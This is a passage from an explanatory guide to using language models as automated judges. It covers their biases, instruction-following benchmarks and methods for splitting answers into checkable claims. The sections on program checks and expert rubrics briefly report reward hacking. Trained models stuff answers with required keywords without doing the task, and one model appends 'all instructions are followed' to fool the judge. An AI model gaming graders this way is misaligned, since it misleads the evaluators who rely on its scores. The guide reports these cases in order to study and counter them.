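Longer answers tend to include more detail, which a judge may treat as a sign of quality. Zarei and colleagues first had models write summaries without strictly controlling their length. The longer summary won 74 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. After the models revised each summary to be close to a tenth of the article's length, the average gap fell to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57 per cent. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article.

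Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, compared with about 0.25 for the unrestricted summaries. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b served as judges in both studies, so newer models can't fully explain the difference. The task probably matters too. Zarei and colleagues' summaries were close to paraphrases of each other, which left the judges little except length and position to tell them apart. Norman and colleagues warn against applying their result to other tasks and rubrics.

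An evaluator can test whether padding affects a judge's verdicts by taking answers that people have already labelled and adding sentences that repeat what the answer already says, such as "As mentioned, the novel came out in 2009." The padding adds no new claim, so the verdict on factuality should stay the same. The share of verdicts that change measures the judge's error.

### The judge's own family

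A judge may favor answers from its own model or from related models by the same developer. This bias is hard to measure because a judge that often picks its own family's answers may be right to do so. To address this, Awuni and colleagues had four model families judge answers from all four, in every pairing and in both orders. Their results for two of the families show why the choice of comparison matters.

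| Share of support in pairwise comparisons | Qwen 2.5 | Yi 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From the family's own judge to the family's answers | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| From the same judge to other families' answers | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| From the other judges to the family's answers | 54.4% | 42.1% |

The first and third rows compare different judges on the same answers. By that measure, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points. The figure was 3.4 points for Llama 3.1 and 8.4 for Gemma 2. The first two rows suggest a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge and none for the Yi judge, but they mix bias with quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's were the weakest.

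The family effect probably comes from familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text, and text from the judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per word or word fragment, as text from other families. Adjusting for predictability shrank the family effect by 61 per cent, though the researchers don't take this as proof that familiarity causes the effect.

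These four families date from 2024, and evidence on newer models is mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges and found modest leniency towards their own families after allowing for answer quality and each judge's strictness. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant self-preference in any of three families, and Zarei and colleagues found none overall for the one model that both wrote and judged summaries.

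Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, so it is safer to use a judge from a family that is not under test. If that isn't possible, judges from at least two other families should mark a sample of the same answers to check whether the original judge favours its own family's answers more than they do.

### A confident tone

False statements can be persuasive when they sound firm and precise. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) note that an exact percentage that does not appear in the cited source may make a claim sound more authoritative to users. It could mislead an automated judge in the same way, especially if the judge must rely on the wording without evidence.

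The size of this error is less clear than that of the others. Norman and colleagues' audit covered order and length but not tone, and Awuni and colleagues' measure of style doesn't isolate hedging. An evaluator can measure the error directly by writing each of a set of human-labelled false claims in a plain version ("Novel C follows a locksmith") and a firm one ("Without question, Novel C follows a locksmith"). If the judge passes 6 per cent of the plain versions and 15 per cent of the firm ones, a confident tone adds 9 percentage points to its rate of missed errors. Adding "perhaps" would make a poorer test, because it weakens the claim and some guidelines are more lenient towards hedged mistakes.

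### Changed verdicts on repeated runs

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same answer because language models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 per cent at temperature 1. Some variation remains even at temperature 0, partly because of small numerical differences in how a provider's computers process each request.

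Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges three to five times on each item at temperature 0. The average test–retest reliability, where 1 means perfect repetition, was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. They switched off extended reasoning, so judges that use it may behave differently. They also made sure the service did not reuse earlier replies, which would have made any judge look perfectly stable.

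A judge can be stable and still judge poorly. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability on MT-Bench, at 0.992, and also the strongest order bias. Because it made the same mistake each time, more runs in the same order would never have revealed the bias. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend at least three repeated runs and a test with the order swapped. Providers also update their models, sometimes without notice, so the evaluator should record the model version and date and repeat the tests later.

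### Strict and lenient judges

A judge without any of these biases can still apply a stricter standard than people would. Chae and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts on its own answers to the fire-safety questions with human raters' verdicts. The table shows each outcome as a share of all answers.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

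The judge and the human graders agreed on 88.3 per cent of answers. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8 per cent of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9 per cent. The human graders had accepted 72.0 per cent, so the judge rejected 15 per cent of the good answers. It marked 37.9 per cent of answers as wrong, compared with 28.0 per cent for the human graders. GPT-4o was grading its own answers, but its strictness outweighed any bias in their favour.

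Some of the rejected answers were correct but less specific than the judge required. Others gave more detail than a short official reply, and the judge counted the extra detail as a fault. Valjakka and colleagues found the same problem with short reference answers. In Chae and colleagues' study, the few wrongly accepted answers included generic ones that left out a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

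Judges can also interpret the same instructions differently. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello collected 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video, and gave three judges the same prompt and the same text from each video. Depending on the subject area, GPT-5.2 found 12.2 to 18.7 per cent of claims unsupported, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast found 3.7 to 6.5 per cent unsupported.

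Most of the gap came from the label "overstated", which means that a claim exaggerates what the video conveyed. GPT-5.2 gave this label to at least 60 per cent of the claims it judged unsupported, while the other two judges used it much less often. Without it, GPT-5.2's rate of unsupported claims for general-knowledge questions would fall from 18.7 to about 7.4 per cent, close to the other judges' totals.

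Comparing GPT-5.2 with human annotators did not clearly show who was right. Out of 102 claims, one annotator accepted 12 that GPT-5.2 had flagged. The researchers attribute this to the model's stricter standard for overstatement. A second annotator, who labelled a different sample, agreed with GPT-5.2 on 94 per cent of claims. How strict a judge appears therefore depends partly on the person it is compared with. The prompt should specify how much exaggeration is acceptable and include one example that passes and one that fails.

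### What a panel adds

An evaluator can also combine several judges. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI systems can find and fix the flaws in proposed software designs. Its rubrics contain 1,726 criteria, drawn from problems that experts raised in real design reviews and the solutions they agreed on. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) each judge a response three times against every criterion, and the median of the nine judgments determines the mark. Testing 23 systems produced 39,698 pairs of response and criterion. In 85.8 per cent of these pairs, all nine judgments agreed on whether the response met the criterion.

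Two people independently marked 852 of the pairs and agreed with each other on 89.6 per cent.

| Agreement with | One automated judgment, on average | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Reviewer 2 | 88.5% | 89.7% |

A single judgment thus agreed with a person about as often as the two people agreed with each other, and taking the majority of nine judgments raised agreement by only about one percentage point. If each judgment were independently wrong one time in ten, a majority of nine would be wrong less than once in a thousand. But the panel contradicted the two reviewers on 32 of the 763 criteria on which the reviewers agreed, or 4.2 per cent. The judges evidently make many of the same errors, and voting can't remove those.

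In all 32 of those errors, the panel withheld credit that both reviewers had given. The panel marked 22.4 per cent of criteria as met, while the reviewers marked 27.7 and 32.3 per cent. The prompt may have contributed, since it tells the judge to give no credit for partial coverage and not to infer anything a response does not state. This strictness distorts rankings less than error rates, because it lowers every system's score. When the researchers compared two systems on each of 14 tasks, the panel put them in the same order as Reviewer 1 on 12 tasks and as Reviewer 2 on 11.

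The choice of judges also affects the result. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a panel altered 18.5 per cent of pairwise outcomes, relative to a panel balanced across model families. Choi and colleagues report high agreement among four judges on 250 answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.867), but two of the judges were GPT-5 models and two were Gemini 2.5 models. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if the judges had come from four developers.

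Human review is most useful for claims on which a panel's judges disagree. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's three judges agreed on 87.7 per cent of claims, which leaves about 1,470 for a person to examine. People should also check a sample of the unanimous verdicts, since the judges may all have made the same error.

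## Judging whether an answer follows the instruction

An answer may meet some of a prompt's requests and miss others, so the evaluator should first split the prompt into requirements and decide how to check each one.

### From a prompt to a checklist

Suppose the user who wants five Lisbon novels published since 2000, with one sentence on each, adds three conditions. No sentence may exceed 20 words, the answer must not use the word "masterpiece", and the descriptions should help the user choose a book for a holiday. The table below lists the eight requirements in this longer prompt and shows whether one hypothetical answer meets each. All five books in the answer are real, but one sentence has 26 words, and Novel K came out in 1998.

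| Requirement | What the check needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lists five items | A program | Met |
| Gives each item one sentence | A program | Met |
| Keeps every sentence to 20 words | A program | Not met |
| Avoids the word "masterpiece" | A program | Met |
| Every item is a novel | Knowledge | Met |
| At least half of every novel takes place in Lisbon | Knowledge | Met |
| Every novel came out in 2000 or later | Knowledge | Not met |
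| The descriptions help the user choose a holiday book | Judgement | Met |

A program can check the number of items, the lengths and the forbidden word by counting. For requirements like the publication dates, the judge needs a catalogue entry or a review, because a script that reads the date in the answer will pass Novel K if the answer says 2004, even if that date is wrong. Whether a description helps someone choose is a matter of opinion, so the judge needs examples.

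Each requirement should contain one condition that the judge can check. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) audited criteria from existing tests and removed any that called for a subjective preference, relied on missing information or combined several conditions. About 6 per cent were discarded as ambiguous or unverifiable. Two groups of people then marked the remaining criteria independently and agreed at a kappa of 0.81, which is high partly because the unclear criteria had been removed.

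The checklist should leave out features that would be nice to have but that nobody asked for. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a model on such checklists, excludes them because they add noise and push the model towards longer answers. Some requirements, such as replying in the right language, matter even though users rarely state them. *Jais 2* (2026) evaluates a family of Arabic-centred models and gives zero to any answer that is incoherent or in the wrong language, however many stated requirements it meets.

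### Adding up the verdicts

The hypothetical answer meets six of the eight requirements, or 75 per cent. Under all-or-nothing scoring, which gives credit only to answers that meet every requirement, it scores zero.

The share of requirements met also depends on how the evaluator counts them. Five of the requirements apply to each entry separately. The entry must be a single sentence of the required length, and the book must be a novel, be set in Lisbon and be recent enough. Checking these entry by entry gives 25 verdicts, and the three requirements that apply to the whole answer bring the total to 28. Counted this way, the answer meets 26 of 28, or 93 per cent.

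The share of requirements met shows developers how much is going wrong. All-or-nothing scoring better reflects the user's experience when any failure makes the answer useless, for instance when other software will reject a file in the wrong format. But all-or-nothing scores drop quickly as requirements are added. If a model meets each requirement 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will fully satisfy about 60 per cent of prompts with ten requirements and 36 per cent of those with twenty. All-or-nothing scores from tests with checklists of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

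### Requirements that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test that checks answers entirely by program. It uses 25 types of instruction, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. To build its 541 prompts, the researchers attached one to three random instructions to a basic task. They used a language model to find illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, and to reword the prompts that remained. They then checked and edited each prompt by hand.

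Even simple checks can misjudge an answer. If a prompt specifies the last sentence of an email and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text will prevent an exact match. Strict scoring tests the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also tests versions with the asterisks, the first line or the last line removed, and passes the answer if any version passes. This allows for openings like "Sure, here it is:", but it also passes some real failures, such as an answer that is one line too long.

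In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6 per cent of the instructions under strict scoring, but it followed every instruction in only 76.9 per cent of the prompts. Loose scoring raised both figures by about two points. Models have since come close to the maximum. LLM Reference, a website that collects test results, lists a top score of 96.8 in autumn 2026, and the very small LFM3-1.7B scores 96.7.

High scores on IFEval may partly reflect practice on its 25 types of instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFBench to test this, adding 58 new types of constraint to requests from real chatbot users. For example, a response may have to include two statements for every question or put every nth word in French. The test has 300 prompts, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. Models with as few as 2 billion parameters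 were scoring above 80 per cent on IFEval, but leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent on IFBench.

The researchers deliberately included difficult constraints, so that gap alone doesn't prove that models had overfitted to IFEval. One of their training experiments is clearer evidence. They trained a model on IFEval's own types of instruction but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used limits of 1 to 20. This model did consistently worse on IFEval than one trained on the same numbers as the test. It had learned something about particular numbers as well as how to obey a limit.

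Scores on IFBench have risen greatly since its release. In May 2026 Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed the test with the University of Washington, listed Grok 4.20 at 82.9 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 77.1 and GPT-5.5 at 75.9. The leading Claude models scored only 54 to 59, although Claude Opus 4.7 was among the strongest models overall. Ai2 suggests that developers put more training into coding and tool use, and that progress there rarely improves instruction following. It also presents IFBench as a test that models have not yet saturated. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its overall index because the test no longer separated leading models well enough. The company still runs the test, and its *IFBench Benchmark* page listed a top score of 83.3 per cent in November, barely higher than in May.

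### Answers that pass the checks but ignore the task

Program checks don't show whether the answer did the main task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a maths problem about the best price for a flower shop, with instructions to write at least 972 words and include "shoulder", "physical" and other keywords. A model they trained to satisfy constraints kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem.

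In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) saw similar behaviour when they trained a small model on the practice set that accompanies IFBench. The model reached the maximum reward while its median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Some of its answers contained little except the required words.

Their own test, LIFT-Bench, adds requirements about content, which an automated judge checks. Most of its 784 tasks give an outline for a document, with requirements for individual sections. In a document about the ice hockey world championships, for example, the history section must describe the first official tournament, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. A model that writes only the keywords would score close to zero.

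| Average score on LIFT-Bench (maximum 1) | Requirements for separate sections | Requirements for the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The whole-document tasks have far fewer requirements, yet the leading models do worse on them. GPT-5 nano, a small model, matches GPT-5.5 on these tasks, so general ability can't be the whole explanation. Some requirements may contradict each other, because the program that generates the tasks is designed to avoid contradictions within each type of requirement but doesn't check the full list for a task.

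### Rubrics written by experts

When a program can't check most of the requirements, the evaluator needs a rubric for each prompt. For *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) commissioned experts to write 1,645 prompts, each with a rubric of up to 20 criteria. Some prompts contain at least six instructions in a single message. Others test whether a model follows instructions from earlier in a conversation or from a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions. Each prompt's writer also wrote its rubric, so the criteria should match what the writer meant to request. Other people reviewed the criteria.

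The test includes only prompts on which a model had already failed. This makes it demanding, but its scores don't measure how often models fail ordinary requests.

In one example, a user wants five to eight hikes in the Ozarks. The rubric has seven criteria, including the format of the headings and the order of the hikes from shortest to longest. The example answer lists eight hikes in order of the times it gives, but its headings are only bold when they should also be italic and underlined. It meets six of the seven criteria but would score zero because AdvancedIF uses all-or-nothing scoring. A judge without a trail guide can check only that the stated times are in order, so an answer with invented times could pass.

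The automated judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, marks each criterion separately. It had an F1 score of 0.723 when compared with human labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses cases or raises false alarms. The judge in LIFT-Bench scored 0.73. Such errors add up under all-or-nothing scoring. If a judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the criteria that answers meet, and its errors are independent, it will fail about a third of perfect answers to prompts with eight criteria.

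GPT-5 had the highest average on AdvancedIF in November 2025, at 77.9 per cent, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 74.7 and Claude 4 Sonnet at 63.8. The judge makes enough errors that the three-point gap between the top two is weak evidence that GPT-5 follows instructions better. Models had more trouble with conversations and system prompts than with single messages. GPT-5, for example, scored 86.9 on single messages and about 73 on each of the other two.

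He et al. also trained a model with rubrics and found that it learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into passing those answers. They stopped this by adding a criterion against such remarks, and evaluators can do the same.

Expert rubrics take a lot of work to write, which limits the size of these tests. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) has only 75 public prompts, but experts wrote 1,559 criteria for them, or about 21 per prompt.

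### Polished answers that disobey the prompt

A judge may prefer a well-written answer to one that does what the prompt requested. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test called LLMBar to measure this. Each of its 419 items contains an instruction and two answers, only one of which follows it. The researchers took 100 items from existing collections and designed the other 319 to mislead the judge.

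For many of the misleading pairs, the researchers found a second instruction that resembled the original but requested something different. A weak model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answered the second, so the wrong answer was often more polished. The researchers then discarded most pairs that judges based on ChatGPT got right, and checked the rest by hand. Two experts agreed on 95 per cent of a sample of 60 misleading pairs, so the correct choice was usually clear to a careful reader.

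With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5 per cent of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1 per cent of the misleading ones. On the misleading pairs, judges based on ChatGPT and Llama 2 did about as well as random guessing or worse, though the selection of pairs put ChatGPT at a disadvantage.

GPT-4's accuracy on the misleading pairs rose to 80.8 per cent when its prompt included general rules, such as prioritising whether an answer carries out the instruction. It reached 82.8 per cent when GPT-4 also wrote criteria for the instruction and its own reference answer before choosing. However, asking GPT-4 to follow the rules and explain its choice before giving a verdict lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 76.6 per cent. The explanations often focused on the superficial strengths of the polished answer.

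Small judges still have trouble with these pairs. *VERA* (2026) reports 65.0 per cent for a specially trained judge with 8 billion parameters and 70.2 per cent for one with 14 billion, both below GPT-4's result with a plain prompt three years earlier. These results are weak evidence about the much larger models that evaluators often use as judges.

Newer tests more closely match how evaluators now use judges. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has judges rank several answers to the same instruction and reports significant deficiencies in current judges. *RubricEval* (2026) tests judges on 3,486 individual criteria. An automated procedure produced its reference labels, which agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.70 on a sample of 160. Some of the apparent judge errors will therefore be errors in the labels.

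### Prompts that are hard to judge

An instruction can be ambiguous. For example, "published since 2000" has two reasonable meanings if Novel K came out in Portuguese in 1998 and in English in 2003. The evaluator can rewrite the prompt, or accept either reading and say so in the checklist. A clarifying question from the model may also be a good response, but a program that counts items will fail it. AdvancedIF leaves out prompts with ambiguous intentions, so a high score there doesn't show that a model handles them well.

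Some prompts contain false premises. For example, a user might request a summary of the sequel to Novel A, which has no sequel. A checklist based only on the prompt's wording would include "summarises the sequel" and reward a model for inventing one. The evaluator should replace this item with "says that there is no sequel". To catch such cases, evaluators need to check the premises of every prompt before writing its checklist.

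*Conflicting requirements.* Pyatkin and colleagues describe a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. A model will struggle to write a usable recipe that obeys this constraint. They removed prompts from IFBench if a model could satisfy only the task or only the constraint. An evaluator who keeps such prompts should decide in advance which requirement takes priority. For example, a developer's standing instructions might override a user's request.

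*Refusals and partial answers.* "Sorry, I can't recommend books" fails two of the eight requirements on the Lisbon checklist, because it doesn't list five items or help the user choose. It meets a third by avoiding the word "masterpiece". The other five apply to entries in the list, and a poorly designed program could mark them all as met because there are no entries to check. The refusal would then score 75 per cent, the same as the answer with five real novels.

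Counting entry by entry prevents this if each missing entry counts as failing all five of its checks. The refusal then meets one of 28 requirements. An answer with three suitable novels meets 17, or 61 per cent, which is a fair score for a partly finished job. Some tests, such as Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, screen out unhelpful answers first. If a refusal is the right response, for example to a dangerous request, the checklist should say so.

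### Demands that a truthful answer cannot meet

Scoring missing entries as failures is unfair when the entries don't exist. Suppose the user narrows the date from "since 2000" to March 2004, and only three Lisbon novels came out that month. The table shows how four answers would score on the 28 requirements, assuming their descriptions are equally helpful.

| Answer | Judge reads only the answer | Judge also looks up the books |
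|---|---|---|
| Three suitable novels and a note that there are no others | 61% | 61% |
| Three suitable novels and two invented ones | 100% | 79% |
| Three suitable novels and two from other years with false dates | 100% | 93% |
| Three suitable novels and two from other years, with their true dates | 93% | 93% |

Looking up the books identifies the invented ones and the false dates, but both answers still score higher than the honest answer with three novels. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't solve this either, because the honest answer fails along with the others.

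The evaluator can fix this by changing the requirement to "lists five suitable novels, or all of them if there are fewer, and says so". If only three exist, an honest answer then meets every requirement and has only three entries to check. The statement that there are no other suitable novels is also a claim, and it would be false if a model stopped at three when twenty existed.

Factual errors can also cancel the credit for following instructions. In a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, a document that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This removes the incentive to fill a list with invented items. Evaluators who want to know why an answer failed should still record separately whether it followed the instruction and whether it was factual.

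AdvancedIF avoids prompts that overlap with factuality, so its scores don't show what a model will do when a prompt asks for five items and it can't find five real ones. An evaluator can test this by searching a catalogue for conditions that only two or three books meet, then writing prompts that ask for five such books.

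## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

Long answers often mix true and false claims, even within a sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40 per cent of the sentences combined supported and unsupported pieces. Automated judges therefore usually check short claims, each against its own evidence. A claim extractor, normally a prompted language model, lists the claims. If it leaves something out or changes the meaning, the score will be wrong even if the judge assesses every listed claim correctly.

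### One sentence, step by step

Suppose a user asks about a novelist, Writer P, and the answer contains this sentence:

> She published Novel L in 2008, won a national prize for it in 2010 and is the most moving writer of her generation.

It has two facts, an opinion and a pronoun that refers to someone named earlier.

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| Find checkable content | The whole sentence, because it contains at least one checkable fact. (The extractor would discard "I hope this helps!") |
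| Split it | "She published Novel L in 2008." "She won a national prize for it in 2010." "She is the most moving writer of her generation." |
| Restore missing context | "Writer P published Novel L in 2008." "Writer P won a national prize for Novel L in 2010." "Writer P is the most moving writer of her generation." |
| Drop what cannot be verified | "Writer P published Novel L in 2008." "Writer P won a national prize for Novel L in 2010." |

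Claims need their context restored because the judge usually sees each one alone, and a search for "she won a national prize for it" would find nothing useful. Dropping the opinion raises precision from 67 to 100 per cent if the evidence supports both facts and the judge would have marked the opinion as unsupported.

The order of the steps varies. Before splitting, the extractor in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) restores context and lists relationships that the claims must preserve, such as cause, negation and who said what. It skips a sentence if the surrounding text doesn't make clear what the sentence refers to.

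### FActScore: every fact in a biography

Most later methods derive from FActScore, which splits an answer into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. An answer's score is the share of its facts that are supported, so an answer with 21 supported facts out of 30 scores 70 per cent. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. The systems were InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model; ChatGPT; and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine. InstructGPT also drafted a list of the facts in each biography, and human annotators corrected the lists. Other annotators then marked each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. For a tenth of the data, two annotators labelled each fact independently, and they agreed on 96 per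 cent of labels for InstructGPT, 90 per cent for ChatGPT and 88 per cent for PerplexityAI.

The systems scored 42.5, 58.3 and 71.5 per cent respectively. Irrelevant facts counted against them. Leaving those facts out would raise PerplexityAI's score by about 14 points, to about 85 per cent.

Checking by hand cost about 4 US dollars per biography, so the researchers also automated it. For each system, the best automated version came within two points of the human score. This compares only overall scores, in which wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out.

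Biographies suit this method because most of their statements are specific and undisputed, and Wikipedia covers its subjects fairly consistently. Even so, when the researchers examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, five were subjective and another three were annotators' mistakes. The score gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong month of birth lowers it as much as a wrong profession.

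### VeriScore: only what can be verified

Opinions, advice and invented examples are much more common outside biographies. Turning them all into claims penalizes a model for text that nobody could verify. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims, defined as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. "Writer P won a national prize for Novel L in 2010" can stay whole under this definition, whereas FActScore might divide it into the prize, the book and the year.

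VeriScore extracts claims from one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before it and one after it as context. For question answering, the input also includes the question. The extractor can therefore replace "she" with "Writer P" as it writes the claim, without a separate step to restore context.

Three people compared the claims VeriScore extracted from 120 texts, drawn from eight sources, with those extracted by SAFE, a search-based checker. They judged which list had more verifiable and less unverifiable content, and chose VeriScore's in 93 per cent of 360 judgements. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged SAFE, because the researchers left out its relevance check to save time and money. It also measured only verifiability, which VeriScore was designed to improve, and did not test whether the lists were complete.

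A second test supports the result. The extractor found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies but only 0.03 in short stories, so it rarely turned fiction into factual claims.

Some statements cannot be split into smaller claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct, not political disagreements. Shorter claims about Johnson and impeachment would be easier to check, but none would have the same meaning as the original sentence.

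### DnDScore: how much context to put back

Restoring context to a claim puts back some of the information that splitting removed. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) uses a made-up biography of the film director Quentin Tarantino to show how these steps conflict. The biography wrongly says that he was born in 1902, and later that "he was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema".

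| Claims after splitting | True? | Same claims with context restored | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was a director. | Yes | Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director. | No |
| He worked in 1930s cinema. | No | Quentin Tarantino worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director. | No |
| He was highly influential in the field of directing. | Yes | Quentin Tarantino was highly influential in the field of directing in the 1930s. | No |

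The claims on the left omit the director's name. All three on the right include it, but they also include the wrong decade, so one mistake counts three times. Restoring context before splitting instead gives repeated credit for the same true claim, because the extractor adds "an American filmmaker" to several sentences and then extracts "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" from each.

How evaluators prepare claims has a large effect on scores. With FActScore's verification method and the same biographies from 12 models, the average score was 33.0 per cent after splitting alone, 46.0 per cent when the researchers restored context after splitting, and 44.6 per cent when they restored it before splitting. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless the evaluators prepared their claims in the same way.

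DnDScore gives the judge both versions of each claim. The short version is the claim to check, and the longer one identifies whom or what it is about. The judge can then accept that Tarantino was a director while rejecting the decade. This also limits the harm when the added context is wrong. In one case, the extractor attached another wrestler's real name to the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The judge rejected "began his wrestling career" when it saw only the longer version, but accepted it when it saw both.

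When Wanner and colleagues extracted short and longer versions of each claim in a single step, the average score was 35.9 per cent for the short versions alone, 47.7 for the longer ones alone and 51.6 for the pairs. Judging the pairs instead of the short versions alone changed 17 per cent of verdicts, almost always from unsupported to supported. One typical claim was "She has appeared in several television series", which the judge could support once "she" was identified as Susan Sarandon. A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, but the researchers report that human checks on a subset agreed with this pattern.

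### VeriFact: incomplete and missing facts

A claim can lose conditions as well as names when it is extracted from an answer. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer about what would happen to the price of gold if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the claim that the price "could drop by 20-50% or more" but omitted the condition, which turned a hypothetical into a general forecast.

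Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted and judged 12.7 per cent of them incomplete. Of these, 51 per cent lacked a condition, 38 per cent had an ambiguous name or term, and 6 per cent left out one side of a comparison. The annotators also found that an average of 1.2 relationships between events per answer, such as one event causing another, were missing from the extracted claims.

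VeriFact adds a repair step in which three language models look for incomplete claims and for words in the answer that no claim covers. If any model reports a problem, a model rewrites the claim with its missing context or writes a new claim for the missing relationship. A single model agreed only weakly with people about which claims had problems (average kappa 0.33). Together, the three caught 89 per cent of the incomplete claims and 85 per cent of the missing facts that people had identified. They also raised false alarms, but rewriting a sound claim usually does little damage.

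For the main test, annotators corrected the claim lists for answers that had given SAFE particular trouble.

| Extractor | Incomplete claims | Missing facts per answer | Human-written facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| VeriFact | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |

These rates are far above the 12.7 per cent in the first sample because the researchers chose difficult answers. GPT-4o measured the results and was one of the three models in the repair step, which could have favoured VeriFact. However, a version that used only the other two models left just 26.3 per cent of claims incomplete, so GPT-4o's double role can't explain most of the improvement.

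When people repaired the incomplete claims by hand, 24.9 per cent of the verdicts changed. Fewer claims were supported and more were contradicted, so leaving claims incomplete makes models look more accurate than they are. In the DnDScore experiments, by contrast, adding context raised scores. The kind of context probably explains the difference. Adding a name helps the judge find evidence for a true claim, while adding a condition makes the claim more specific and exposes errors that the judge could not see in the shorter version.

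### ElementCheck: splitting only when necessary

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids many of these losses by keeping each sentence whole. It discards sentences with nothing to check, replaces pronouns in the rest, and lists pairs of things that each remaining sentence connects. For Writer P's sentence, the pairs might be Writer P and Novel L, Novel L and 2008, Novel L and the prize, and the prize and 2010.

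The pairs form a network, which serves as a rough measure of complexity. If everything in it connects, and no two items are more than three links apart, the judge checks the complete sentence at once. This is the case for Writer P's sentence, where the two years are exactly three links apart. (The opinion stays in the sentence, so the judge's prompt should say how to treat it.)

For a more complex sentence, the judge checks each pair separately but reads the full sentence each time, so that words such as "not" and "allegedly" are not lost. The sentence fails if any pair is contradicted. If some pairs remain uncertain, the method writes a new claim about that part of the sentence and searches for evidence again.

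To test this, the researchers took claims that people had already labelled and matched them to their original sentences, which gave 5,020 sentences from 380 answers. They compared methods by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for each label, so that a method can't score well just by choosing the most common label. All the methods compared here used GPT-4o-mini and covered the same 2,468 sentences.

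| Method | Supported or not | Supported, contradicted or not enough information |
|---|---|---|
| ElementCheck | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| VeriScore | 74.4% | 51.8% |
| FastFact, another claim-based method | 65.1% | 48.0% |

ElementCheck is better than VeriScore at telling a contradiction from a lack of evidence, but no better at deciding whether a sentence is supported. Choosing sentences by complexity cut the share needing a second search from 58.6 to 21.4 per cent without lowering accuracy. The network may contribute little, because using it to choose sentences was less than one point more accurate than choosing the same number at random.

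Because ElementCheck gives one verdict per sentence, an evaluator who needs the share of false claims must still split the answer.

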